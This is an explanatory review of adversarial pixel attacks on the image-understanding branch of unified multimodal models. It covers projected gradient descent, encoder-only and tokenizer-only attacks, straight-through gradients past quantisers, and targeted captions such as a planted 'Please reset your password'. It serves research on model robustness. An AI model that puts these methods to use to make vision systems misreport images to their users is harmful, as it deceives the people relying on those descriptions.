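# Adversarial attacks on the understanding branch of unified multimodal models

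## What is a unified multimodal model, and what is an attack on its understanding branch?

A unified multimodal model (UMM) is a single AI model that can answer questions about images and generate or edit them. Earlier systems used separate models for these tasks. A vision-language model takes in a picture and produces only text. An image generator, usually a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture step by step, takes in text and produces a picture. UMMs combine both abilities in a system built around one language model. Since 2024, several developers have released open UMMs, including Chameleon from Meta, Janus-Pro from DeepSeek and BAGEL from ByteDance.

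Inside such a model, the understanding branch turns an input image into a text answer, and the generation branch encodes, produces or edits images. An adversarial attack on the understanding branch slightly alters the pixels of an input image, so that a person still recognises the picture but the model describes it wrongly. In *Cross-Branch Conflict as a Shield* (2026), Tan, Li and colleagues altered images in this way, and BAGEL, a unified model, then produced descriptions such as "toy dinosaur" and "patterned surface". The paper is mainly about image editing, and the descriptions are illustrations, not a measured failure rate. A result from an actual unified model is still unusual, because most of the evidence on altered images comes from single components of UMMs or from vision-language models that only output text.

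### From a photograph to a sentence

Suppose someone gives Janus-Pro a photograph of a dog on a beach, 1,200 pixels wide and 800 high, and asks, "What is in this picture?" *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes used in processing the image. The model first shrinks the photograph until its long side measures 384 pixels, which makes it 256 pixels high, and then fills the rest of a 384 × 384 square with flat grey.

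The square then enters the encoder, a vision transformer (ViT) called SigLIP. A ViT cuts an image into small patches, here 16 × 16 pixels each, and computes a list of numbers for each patch. These numbers are the patch's features, and they also depend on the other patches. The dog photograph gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches, a third of them blank grey. Google trained SigLIP to match images with their captions, so its features mainly capture what a caption would mention (a dog, sand, waves) and less of the exact texture of the fur.

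SigLIP's features then pass through a projection layer, which Chen and colleagues call the understanding adaptor. The language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and SigLIP's features do not fit that format, so the adaptor, a small two-layer network, converts them. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, each of the 576 feature lists becomes a list of 4,096 numbers, and these lists join those for the question's words in one sequence.

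The language model processes the sequence and assigns each of the roughly 100,000 entries in its vocabulary a probability of being the next piece of text. It picks one, perhaps "A", adds it to the sequence and repeats ("A dog", "A dog runs") until it produces an end marker. These pieces form the text output.

Su, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *UniGame*, write this path compactly. Let x be the image, q the question and a the answer. The encoder and the projection layer together compute z = Enc(x), a table of numbers that in the example has 576 rows and 4,096 columns. The language model then computes p(a | z, q), the probability of the answer given the table and the question. Since the model writes piece by piece, that probability is a product:

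p(a | z, q) = p(a₁ | z, q) × p(a₂ | a₁, z, q) × p(a₃ | a₁, a₂, z, q) × …

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss −log p(a | z, q) for correct answers. An attacker can use the same expression, but adjusts the pixels instead of the weights.

In Janus-Pro, the language model receives the dog photograph only as z, so a change to the picture can alter the description only by altering z. If an altered photograph of a dog produces features like those of a toy dinosaur, the language model receives no second encoding of the photograph that could correct the error. Some other designs do include a second encoding of the same image, and an attacker then has to know which encoding the text answer depends on.

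### Which encoder stands behind a description

Understanding images relies mostly on high-level meaning, while generating them requires fine detail such as texture and colour, according to *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026). Chen and colleagues argue that using one encoder for both jobs often weakens understanding. Janus-Pro-7B scores 79.2 on MMBench, a test of image understanding, while TokenFlow-XL, a unified model with a 13-billion-parameter language model, scores 68.9. The two models differ in training data and much else, so the gap is weak evidence about encoders in particular. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *UniTok* that training an encoder for meaning does not inherently conflict with training it to rebuild images. Developers have built models based on both views.

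The literature mostly sorts UMMs by how they generate images. *InternVL-U* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates models that predict an image token by token (a token is one unit in the model's sequence) from models that use diffusion, alone or in a hybrid. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced BAGEL, divides the models that use diffusion by whether the diffusion component sits outside the language model or inside the same transformer.

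For an attack on descriptions, the encoder on the input side is what matters, so this sorting is not much help. Janus-Pro generates images token by token, as Chameleon does, but it describes photographs from SigLIP features, much as BAGEL does.

| Model | What an attacker must disturb to change a description | What encodes images for generation |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | SigLIP ViT encoder | A separate discrete tokenizer |
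| InternVL-U | ViT encoder | A separate VAE |
| BAGEL | SigLIP2 ViT encoder; possibly the VAE encoder too, in mixed image-and-text sessions | A separate VAE |
| Chameleon, Emu3, UniTok-based models | Encoder of the discrete tokenizer | The same tokenizer |
| Show-o2, TUNA | VAE encoder or the layers built on it | The same combined encoder |

A VAE, or variational autoencoder, is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, so its encoder keeps the detail needed to rebuild the image. InternVL-U separates the roles of the ViT and the VAE most cleanly. Its language model receives only ViT features of an input image, and Tian and colleagues reserve the VAE for images the model generates. An attack that scrambled the VAE's output but left the ViT's intact would not change InternVL-U's description of the image.

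BAGEL (Deng et al.) separates understanding from generation less cleanly. Its understanding encoder is a ViT initialized from SigLIP2, a successor to SigLIP. The ViT accepts images of up to 980 × 980 pixels, and a two-layer connector passes its features to a language model derived from Qwen2.5. BAGEL also uses a VAE from the image generator FLUX. When a user asks a simple question about a photograph, the ViT encodes the photograph. But when a sequence mixes images and text, later text may also draw on the VAE encoding of earlier images. An attacker who wants the model to produce a wrong sentence in the middle of an editing session may therefore have to disturb both encoders.

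Chameleon, Emu3 and the UniTok-based models use the same discrete tokens to read images and to generate them. The tokens come from a discrete image tokenizer, an encoder that turns an image into a sequence of entries from a fixed codebook. According to *MoMa* (2024), Chameleon's tokenizer turns a 512 × 512 image into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192, and these tokens belong to the same vocabulary as the text. To generate an image, the model predicts 1,024 such tokens and a decoder converts them to pixels (*Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*, 2024). *Emu3* (2024) reports that its model uses 4,096 tokens for an image of the same size, from a codebook of 32,768.

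Emu3's developers trained one transformer on text, images and video, then fine-tuned one version to generate images and another to answer questions about them. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) don't consider this full unification. The separate fine-tuning matters little to an attacker, since images enter both versions through the same tokenizer.

UniTok is a tokenizer, not a complete model. Ma and colleagues build a UMM on it by passing its codebook vectors through a projection layer into a language model. UniTok splits each feature into several parts and matches each part against a separate codebook (*Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, 2026). In all of these models, the attacker must move the encoder's output far enough that different codebook entries become the nearest ones. The model also works from the altered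 tokens if the user asks for an edit instead of a description.

Show-o2 and TUNA stack the two kinds of encoder. According to *OpenVision 3* (2026), Show-o2 computes semantic and low-level features from a VAE's output and merges them, while TUNA connects a VAE to a ViT. Every pixel change must therefore pass through the VAE to affect a description, so an attacker can target the VAE's output or the merged features computed from it.

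### The size of the change and its aim

Formally, the attacker replaces the image x by

x′ = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Here δ is the perturbation, with one number for each colour value of each pixel, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any colour value may change. To keep the image valid, any value that would fall outside the permitted range is set to the nearest limit. Tan and colleagues, like many others, set ε to 8/255. The 255 is there because images are usually stored with red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255.

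One sandy pixel of the beach has a red value of 200, a green value of 170 and a blue value of 120. Under a budget of 8/255, the attacker may set the red anywhere from 192 to 208, the green anywhere from 162 to 178 and the blue anywhere from 112 to 128. A brighter pixel with a red value of 250 has less room, from 242 to 255, because 255 is the maximum. A change of 8 is about 3% of the full range, and hardly anyone would see it on a single pixel. The attacker has a lot of freedom because there are so many pixels. A 384 × 384 image has 442,368 colour values, and the attacker can set each one independently to any of up to 17 levels.

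The budget ε limits how much any single value can change, not the total change. With a budget of 8, an attack may change every value by 8 but may not change even one value by 9, though the second image would look far more like the original. ε is therefore a proxy for what people notice, used because it is simple to compute and easy to compare across experiments. Two perturbations with the same ε can differ in how visible they are, especially on smooth areas such as sky.

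In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong description and looks for the δ within the budget that maximizes −log p(a | Enc(x + δ), q), where a is the correct answer. The attacker doesn't choose which wrong answer the model gives, such as BAGEL's "toy dinosaur". In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a description a* in advance, say "a cat asleep on a sofa", and looks for the δ within the budget that minimizes −log p(a* | Enc(x + δ), q). This is normally harder, because a great many descriptions of the dog are wrong but only a few match the chosen one.

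An attacker can pursue either aim without working with the text output. Since a description depends on the image only through z, the attacker can instead push the encoder's features away from those of the original picture, or pull them towards those of another picture. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, took the second approach. Without using the language model, they altered an image until its tokens resembled those of a target image that fitted the caption they wanted. The language model then produced that caption when given the altered image's tokens.

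### What the attacker has access to

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the weights of the encoder, the projection layer and the language model, and can therefore calculate how each pixel affects each word of the answer. Anyone has this access to BAGEL and Janus-Pro because their developers published the models.

Grey-box access covers the encoders only. An attacker can achieve a lot with it, as the experiment by Bhagwatkar and colleagues indicates. It also takes less computation to use, since by their estimate the language model has ten to a hundred times as many parameters as the tokenizer. Tan and colleagues also assume a grey-box setting but define it more loosely, as access either to the target model's visual encoders or to a surrogate, another UMM with a similar encoder design. With a surrogate, success depends on whether the same perturbation affects both encoders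 similarly, which has to be tested separately.

The line is easy to blur in practice because UMMs borrow public encoders and then often change them. BAGEL's developers kept the FLUX VAE frozen during training, so anyone who downloads it has the exact encoder BAGEL uses. But they started BAGEL's ViT from SigLIP2 and then changed it in training. Janus-Pro's last training stage also adjusts its SigLIP encoder, as in its predecessor, Janus. An attacker who optimises an image on the public SigLIP checkpoint is therefore using an encoder closely related to Janus-Pro's but not identical to it.

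Black-box attackers have no access to the model's internals. At best they can submit images and read the answers, as most people can with a commercial system whose design is secret. They can search by trial and error, or optimise the image on a surrogate model and hope that it also works on the target. Braun and colleagues instead use "white-box" for attackers who can interfere with the training process itself and "black-box" for those who can interfere only with the training data.

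### Attacks that go by similar names

An attack on the understanding branch changes an image's pixels so that a model nobody has tampered with gives a false account of the picture, even when the request is ordinary. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. A backdoor is a hidden response that someone plants by tampering with a model's training and that a trigger, such as a particular word, later sets off. Trick questions, such as those in the test set AdVQA, mislead a model through ambiguous wording or distracting details in the scene, without changing the pixels.

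Papers do not always follow these distinctions. In *UniGame*, Su and colleagues report a gain of 6.2% on AdVQA as "adversarial robustness", but that number measures resistance to misleading questions, not to altered pixels. Tan and colleagues cite *UniGame* as a demonstration that UMMs are open to jailbreaks, although it is a training method meant to make a model's understanding and generation more consistent with each other.

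The formula x′ = x + δ applies whether an attacker or the picture's owner adds δ. An attacker may want a model to misreport the picture to its user, while an owner may alter a portrait before posting it so that other people's models cannot make use of it. Tan and colleagues write from the owner's side and call the person who runs the optimisation the defender, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues treat much the same kind of computation as the threat. An owner may be content with any wrong description, but has to fix the perturbation before knowing which model will process the picture, and cannot change copies that others have already saved. An attacker who wants a particular false description can usually choose the model first, and can try again if the first image fails.

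## How is an image altered so that the model describes it wrongly?

Even with a budget of 8/255, there are too many ways to alter the dog photograph to try them all. An attacker instead chooses each change to the pixels using the gradient, which lists, for every colour value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower a number that the network computes, and how steeply. Software can calculate these slopes for all the colour values at once.

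### The projected gradient method

The usual algorithm is the projected gradient method, or PGD (short for "projected gradient descent"). The attacker picks a loss, which is the number to raise, and a step size α, often a single brightness step (1/255). Then:

1. Take the original image and, for some losses, add a little random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the loss.
3. Run the calculation backwards to get the gradient, one slope for each colour value.
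4. Raise by α every colour value whose slope is positive, and lower by α every value whose slope is negative.
5. Set any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
6. Return to step 2, between 10 and 500 times in the experiments below.

In symbols, steps 2 to 5 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))],

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and Π is the clipping in step 5. To lower a loss instead, the attacker subtracts the step.

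The sandy pixel starts with a red value of 200. While its slope is positive, a step of 1/255 raises the value by 1 each round until it reaches 208 after eight rounds, where clipping holds it. If changes elsewhere in the picture later turn the slope negative, the value drops back to 207. A pixel with a tiny slope moves just as far as one with a steep slope, because the formula uses only the slope's sign. This suits a budget that limits each value separately, since changing one value doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

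PGD can get stuck at an image that no small step improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much this matters on small classifiers of handwritten digits and photographs. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image. The runs ended at very different images with similar losses, and the loss levelled off after a few steps. They concluded that other attacks relying on gradients alone would be unlikely to do much better. Their networks were far smaller than a vision-language model, so their conclusion is only a rough guide here.

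### Why changes too small to see add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives the best-known explanation of why such small changes work. For example, a feature might be a weighted sum of all the colour values in a 512 × 512 image, where each value is between 0 and 1. The image has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values, each with a weight of +0.001 or −0.001. The attacker may change each value by 8/255, or about 0.031.

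If the attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one, each change adds about 0.00003 to the feature. All of them push the same way, so the total is

786,432 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 24.7.

Now suppose that the changes are the same size but that a coin toss decides each direction. Most of them cancel, and the feature typically moves by only

√786,432 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.028

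The aligned change moves the feature almost 900 times as far as a random change typically does (one standard deviation), although both use the full budget on every pixel. The gap widens with resolution because the aligned effect grows with the number of values in the image, while the random effect grows only with the square root of that number.

In this example the gradient is the same everywhere, so one step of size ε would give the best possible attack. In real encoders the gradient varies with the input. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and if the linear explanation held literally, an image and its altered version would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculates exactly how a network's output changes along a straight line between two images. It found that the two images lay on different pieces, and that the line towards the altered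 image crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction. Mądry and colleagues likewise found that, as perturbations grew, their direction agreed less and less with the gradient at the original image. A ViT also rescales its features at every layer, so no feature can keep growing in proportion to the perturbation.

A linear approximation of the model explains why a very small perturbation can be enough for an attack, while random noise of the same strength has little effect. The direction it gives is accurate only near the current image, so projected gradient descent (PGD) recalculates the gradient after every small step.

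### Four losses

PGD works with any loss that has a gradient. Four are common in attacks on descriptions:

| What the attacker tries to do | What the attacker needs | Computation at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Make the correct caption unlikely, or a chosen caption likely | The whole model, a question and the caption | Forwards and backwards through the encoder and the language model |
| Move the features away from those of the original image | The encoder | Forwards and backwards through the encoder |
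| Move the features towards those of another image | The encoder and the other image | Forwards and backwards through the encoder |
| Make the model uncertain about its next word | The whole model and a question, but no caption | Forwards and backwards through the encoder and the language model |

An attack on a caption's probability is end-to-end and uses the expression −log p(a | Enc(x + δ), q) from the previous section. It is the only one of the four attacks that directly targets the caption's wording. It also ties the perturbation to one question and one caption.

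Feature-level attacks avoid both ties. Let f(x) stand for the features that the encoder computes from image x. An attacker who just wants a wrong description can raise the distance

1 − cos(f(x + δ), f(x)).

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The targeted version replaces f(x) with the features of a target image and lowers the distance instead of raising it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked discrete tokenizers in much the same way. A targeted attack needs a picture of the desired content, which is easy to get for "a cat asleep on a sofa" and harder for an abstract statement. Even with such a picture, the attacker doesn't directly control the wording of the description, which the language model still generates.

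The last loss is entropy, H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), where p(v) is the probability that the next token is v. H is close to 0 when one token has nearly all the probability, and about 3.9 (with natural logarithms) when the probability is split equally among 50 tokens. An attacker can raise H without knowing the correct description.

PGD cannot increase a smooth measure of distance from the original image's features if it starts from the unaltered image. The distance there is zero, its minimum, so its slope is zero in every direction, and PGD moves only where there is a slope. For example, if an image had one colour value and the encoder multiplied it by 3, changing that value by δ would give a squared distance between the features of 9δ², with a slope of 18δ. The slope is 0 at δ = 0, but it is 0.018 at δ = 0.001, so PGD can start increasing the distance from there.

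A small random perturbation at the start therefore solves the problem. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the same problem in a training method for classifiers, where the loss compares a network's outputs on the clean and altered images. That method avoids it by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. In the one-value example, the sign of the noise also determines the direction of the attack, so different starts can lead to different altered images. The other losses rarely have this problem because the clean image is not usually their exact minimum.

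### How far an attacker gets with the encoder alone

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the untargeted feature-level attack on three vision-language models that only output text: LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OpenFlamingo-9B. The attack uses only their image encoder, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, which, like SigLIP, was trained to match images with captions. Mei and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps of 1/255, with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and evaluated each attack on 500 images.

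CLIP produces a list of features for each patch and a class token, a single list that summarises the whole image. Some earlier attacks pushed the class token away from its original value, but LLaVA and similar models normally use the patch features, so such an attack affects the description only indirectly. Mei and colleagues derive that when the class token changes, the patch features change by at most about 3/√n as much, where n is the number of patches, which gives 3/16 for 256 patches. Their proof drastically simplifies the encoder to a single attention layer that attends almost equally to every patch.

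Their experiments give better support. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches ones written by people. At a budget of 4/255, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, fell from 115.5 to 25.5 when the attack used only the class token and to 7.1 when it used only the patch features. Using both gave 10.5, so adding the class token to the patch features weakened the attack.

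Across the three models, the average COCO caption score fell from 104.8 to 9.8 at a budget of 2/255 and to 5.8 at 4/255, a drop of 94.5%. Question answering was less affected. At 4/255, accuracy fell from 33.3% to 8.1% on TextVQA, which asks about text in the image, but only from 66.2% to 36.3% on VQAv2, which asks more general questions. Mei and colleagues point out that the language model paid more attention to the words of the prompt when answering VQAv2 questions than when writing captions. Another, simpler reason is that a model can often guess the answer to a yes-or-no question without the image, which it cannot do when asked what is written on a sign.

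Mei and colleagues also compared VEAttack with two end-to-end attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B: APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and Ensemble, which combines several attacks. The hours are for the full datasets, but those for the end-to-end attacks are estimated from smaller subsets.

| Attack | Access | COCO caption score | Hours | TextVQA accuracy (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
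| None | – | 115.5 | 1.3 | 37.1 | 0.4 |
| APGD | Whole model | 13.1 | 25.5 | 8.1 | 22.7 |
| Ensemble | Whole model | 3.1 | 41.9 | 0.0 | 37.8 |
| VEAttack, 4/255, 100 steps | Encoder | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| VEAttack, 8/255, 50 steps | Encoder | 5.5 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 4.1 |

Ensemble does the most damage, so access to the language model still helps. VEAttack is much faster, though the reported eightfold saving in time over Ensemble is for the version of VEAttack that takes half as many steps and has a budget of 8/255. With 100 steps and a budget of 4/255, the saving is about fivefold. APGD has access to the whole model but damages captions less than an attack on the encoder. One likely reason is that APGD makes a particular reference caption improbable, and a model that can no longer produce "a dog runs on a beach" may still produce "a puppy by the sea".

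Mei and colleagues extended VEAttack to disturb the language model's internal states as well as the encoder's features. The attack took roughly four times as long, with little benefit. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the caption score fell from 6.3 to 5.4 on Flickr30k but rose from 7.1 to 7.3 on COCO.

The choice of distance mattered far more. With Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, the COCO score at 4/255 fell only to 39.6. Mei and colleagues suggest that a Euclidean attack can put most of its change into a few feature dimensions that the projection layer barely responds to. On VQAv2 at 4/255, Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, reduced accuracy to 33.2%, compared with 38.4% for cosine similarity. This contradicts their claim that cosine similarity was the most effective everywhere.

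Mei and colleagues prove that a linear projection layer cannot completely filter out the disturbance before it reaches the language model if the layer's smallest singular value, the least factor by which it can stretch any input, is above zero. They measured 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which would mean that a change of length 10 in the encoder's features has a length of at least 5.97 after projection. The proof does not cover the two-layer networks that Janus-Pro and BAGEL use between encoder and language model. It also does not show that the model's description will change, because the disturbance might reach the language model without affecting its output.

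An attack that ran for ten steps instead of 100 still cut performance by 84.4%. Raising the perturbation budget above 8/255 did little extra damage, which Mei and colleagues attribute to a gap between the encoder's output and the features that reach the language model. But the caption score was already near zero and could hardly fall further, so the plateau is weak evidence about the features.

### Forcing particular words

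An attacker with access to the whole model can often dictate the caption. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2023) reports a 100% success rate for targeted captions on OpenFlamingo, another model that only outputs text. One target caption was "Please reset your password", which suggests how an attacker might target the person reading the answer. Showing the model four example images with captions before the altered image did not lower the success rate. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that targeted attacks on LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder succeeded almost every time.

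These attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) looked for a single perturbation that works on any image. The target was BLIP, a captioning model from Salesforce. BLIP's developers call it "unified", but it generates only text, so it is not a UMM in the sense used here.

CaptionFool overwrites a few patches of the image as strongly as needed, with no small limit on the change to each pixel, and leaves the rest alone. BLIP's encoder divides a 384 × 384 image into 576 patches and adds a class token, and Parekh counts all 577 as patches. Parekh ran a small batch of photographs through the model, found the patches that received the most attention in each, and kept the ones that came up most often across the batch. The attack then adjusted the contents of those patches over 150 rounds to make BLIP more likely to write "a picture of a" followed by a chosen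 word. A second, lightly weighted term in the loss drew the model's attention to the altered patches. The attack put the same contents in the same patches of every photograph in the batch.

Parekh tested the result on 50 unseen COCO images for each word. The averages for three groups of target words were:

| Target words | 3 patches | 5 patches | 7 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoffensive | 52% | 84% | 94% |
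| Offensive | 61% | 89% | 96% |
| Offensive slang | 46% | 78% | 95% |

The seven patches cover only about 1.2% of the picture, but a person would notice them as squares of strong noise. A second version spread the changes over scattered pixels to look more natural, but had to alter 20% to 35% of the image's pixels. Parekh describes the attack as generating arbitrary captions, but the score seems to count any caption that contains the target word, which is easier to achieve than a whole chosen sentence. For the target "bottle", one caption shown as a success reads "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle". Parekh included slang because keyword filters may miss it, but the percentages measure how often BLIP produced the words, not how often a filter let them through.

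CaptionFool thus requires more access than VEAttack, which needs no access to the language model. However, the attacker can reuse the same set of patches on any photograph, though only against BLIP, the one model that Parekh tested.

### Making the model uncertain

Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2026), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, tested the entropy loss on a screenshot of the BBC homepage, resized to 448 × 448 pixels. They wanted to give website owners a way to stop AI agents from reading their pages. Fifty rounds of PGD raised the average entropy across four open models that output only text: two from the Qwen family and two versions of LLaVA. They calculated entropy over only the 50 most likely candidates for the next piece of text, because using the whole vocabulary made the optimisation unstable.

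Their measure divides the entropy on the altered image by a baseline, which is the higher of the entropy on the clean image and the entropy on an image with random noise of the same maximum strength. With the change limited to 0.01, about 2.5 brightness steps, the best setting raised entropy to 2.3 times the baseline on average. The ratio ranged from 1.28 for LLaVA-1.6 to 3.15 for Qwen3-VL. With no effective limit on the change, the average reached 5.08. An unrestricted patch of 128 × 128 pixels in the middle, about 8% of the screenshot, gave a ratio of 1.94.

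The random noise is a check on the linear example, in which changes without a consistent direction mostly cancel out. In nearly every case, entropy stayed about the same as on the clean screenshot, below 0.6. Only Qwen3-VL became slightly less certain, and only when the noise was effectively unlimited.

But a model can have high entropy and still describe the image correctly. The loss is computed only on the first piece of text after the prompt, where high entropy might just mean that the model could begin with either "The" or "This". Hoscilowicz and Janicki did find five kinds of wrong answer. Some models answered that they could not see the image. Some got the general subject right but the details wrong, described objects that were not there, or switched to another language. Others repeated themselves, usually where entropy was highest. Confident inventions came with smaller rises in entropy,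 so entropy is least informative about the errors that a reader would find hardest to spot. Hoscilowicz and Janicki do not report how often each kind of failure occurred. They also tested closed commercial models, on which images made with the small budget had no effect.

### What has been tried on unified models

None of these experiments measured how often a UMM describes altered images wrongly. Tan and colleagues come closest with their attack on BAGEL. They ran PGD for 100 steps on 512 × 512 images with a budget of 8/255 and an empty text prompt. One part of their loss, almost the same as VEAttack's, raises the average cosine distance between the clean and altered ViT features, measured after BAGEL has converted them for its language model. Another part does the same for the VAE features, and a third reduces the agreement between the ViT and VAE features. The wrong descriptions, such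 as "toy dinosaur", come from this combined loss, so they don't show how attacking the ViT alone would affect BAGEL's answers. They also ran VEAttack on BAGEL for comparison, but scored the edited images, not the descriptions.

Su and colleagues also disturb a UMM's understanding branch, but they do it inside the model. A small three-layer network determines the direction in which each visual token is pushed, and a single learned number determines how strongly. An attacker who can only supply an image cannot change those tokens directly and would have to find pixels that produce the same disturbance.

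Among UMMs, Janus-Pro is probably the one VEAttack's results apply to most directly. Like LLaVA, it describes a photograph using only ViT features projected into a language model. An attack that moves those features far enough should spoil its captions too, but Janus-Pro's encoder is SigLIP rather than CLIP, and the perturbation budget needed is unknown.

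## What changes when the model reads an image as discrete tokens?

In LLaVA and Janus-Pro, a small change in the encoder's features produces a small change in the language model's input. In Chameleon, Emu3 and the UniTok-based models, a quantiser replaces each of the encoder's vectors with the nearest entry in the codebook, and the language model receives only these entries.

### Rounding to the nearest entry

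van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, set out the rule that most discrete tokenizers still follow. If h is the encoder's vector and e₁, e₂, … are the codebook entries, the quantiser passes on

q = eₖ, where k is the entry with the smallest distance ‖h − eₖ‖.

Suppose each vector is a single number and the codebook has two entries, 0 and 1, so the boundary between them is at 0.5. An attacker who moves a feature from 0.48 to 0.51 shifts it by just 0.03, but the output changes from 0 to 1. The same shift from 0.10 to 0.13 has no effect, because 0 is still the nearest entry. Quantisation therefore absorbs some shifts completely and enlarges others, in this case about 33 times.

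Real codebooks are much larger. TiTok, one of the tokenizers that Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked, turns a 256 × 256 image into 128 tokens, each from a codebook of 8,192 entries of 64 numbers each. UniTok has eight codebooks, each with 4,096 entries of eight numbers. With so many entries, the nearest alternative may mean almost the same thing. Crossing a single boundary may do little harm, so the attacker may have to push the vector well past it.

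### Attacking without a gradient

PGD needs a slope to follow, and the quantiser doesn't provide one. In the example, the output is 0 everywhere below the boundary and 1 everywhere above it, so running the calculation backwards through this step gives a slope of zero for every pixel.

Developers run into the same problem when they train a tokenizer. Van den Oord and colleagues got around it with the straight-through estimator, which uses the true codebook entry on the forward pass and copies the gradient unchanged past the quantiser on the backward pass. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to Hinton and describes the estimator as clearly biased. The estimate doesn't depend on how far a feature is from the boundary where its token changes. If the loss rises by 2 for each unit that q rises, the estimator assigns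 a slope of 2 to features at both 0.48 and 0.10, though a step of 0.03 changes the token only for the first. The estimate is often good enough for PGD, which takes many small steps and may eventually reach the boundary.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used the same trick to break defences that had seemed strong only because attackers could not calculate a gradient. This matters for *Q-MLLM* (2025), which adds vector quantisation to a vision-language model to block jailbreaks. Over 2,000 iterations, the attacker's loss fell steadily on LLaVA-1.5 but not on the quantised model, and the paper attributes this to a "fundamental incompatibility" between gradient-based attacks and quantisation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that steps like quantisation make such results hard to interpret. An attack can fail for lack of a usable gradient even when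 images that would fool the model exist. The incompatibility also can't be general, since Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a straight-through estimator to reduce UniTok's classification accuracy to zero.

An attacker can also avoid the quantiser altogether and target the features in front of it.

### The tokenizer-only attack

Bhagwatkar and colleagues did this by looking for the perturbation that solves

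maximize Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖², with every pixel change at most ε,

where hᵢ is the vector for token i before quantisation. This is an untargeted feature-level attack with Euclidean distance. It requires the encoder's weights but not the codebook, a label, a question or the language model.

They also tried measuring the distance after quantisation, which worked less well. They tested FuseLIP-S, a model that matches images with text and reads the images through TiTok, on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished kinds of object. At 4/255, accuracy fell to 37.8% when they measured the distance before quantisation and to 50.2% when they measured it after. The straight-through gradient is the same either way, but their optimiser, APGD, uses the value of the loss to decide which altered image to keep.

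The comparison with end-to-end attacks used Imagenette classifiers built on TiTok, UniTok and a third tokenizer, FlexTok. With 100 iterations on 500 images, the tokenizer-only attack did nearly as much damage as an attack on the whole classifier, except at small budgets. Other results in the paper show a much wider gap. FuseLIP-S classifies 86.0% of unaltered Imagenette images correctly. At a budget of 2/255, its accuracy fell to 70.7% under the tokenizer-only attack and to 2.6% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong end-to-end attacks.

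The gap is also wide on UniTok-MLLM, the unified model that Ma and colleagues built on UniTok, so these figures are direct measurements of how often a UMM's understanding branch fails. They cover short answers to questions, not full descriptions:

| Attack on UniTok-MLLM | VQAv2 (%) | OK-VQA (%) | GQA (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 59.6 | 68.0 | 66.9 |
| Tokenizer only, 2/255 | 43.9 | 27.5 | 46.2 | 39.2 |
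| Tokenizer only, 4/255 | 38.1 | 24.9 | 41.8 | 34.9 |
| Tokenizer only, 16/255 | 30.6 | 21.8 | 37.0 | 29.8 |
| End-to-end, 2/255 | 14.4 | 2.1 | 13.4 | 10.0 |
| End-to-end, 4/255 | 8.5 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 6.4 |

Even with eight times the budget, the tokenizer-only attack does less damage than the end-to-end one. This is probably partly because a model that misreads the image can still guess the right answer, as may have happened with VEAttack on VQAv2. With access to the language model, an attacker can suppress these guesses too. Two of the end-to-end attack's three combined attempts push the model to answer "maybe" or "word", which are wrong for almost any question. The tokenizer-only attack may be nearly as good at just stopping the model from reading the image, but these scores can't separate a guess from a correct reading.

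### When nearly every token changes

The number of tokens such an attack changes is a poor guide to whether it succeeds. In TiTok, at 4/255, attacks that made the larger FuseLIP-B misclassify an image changed 127.0 of the 128 tokens on average, while failed attacks changed 126.0.

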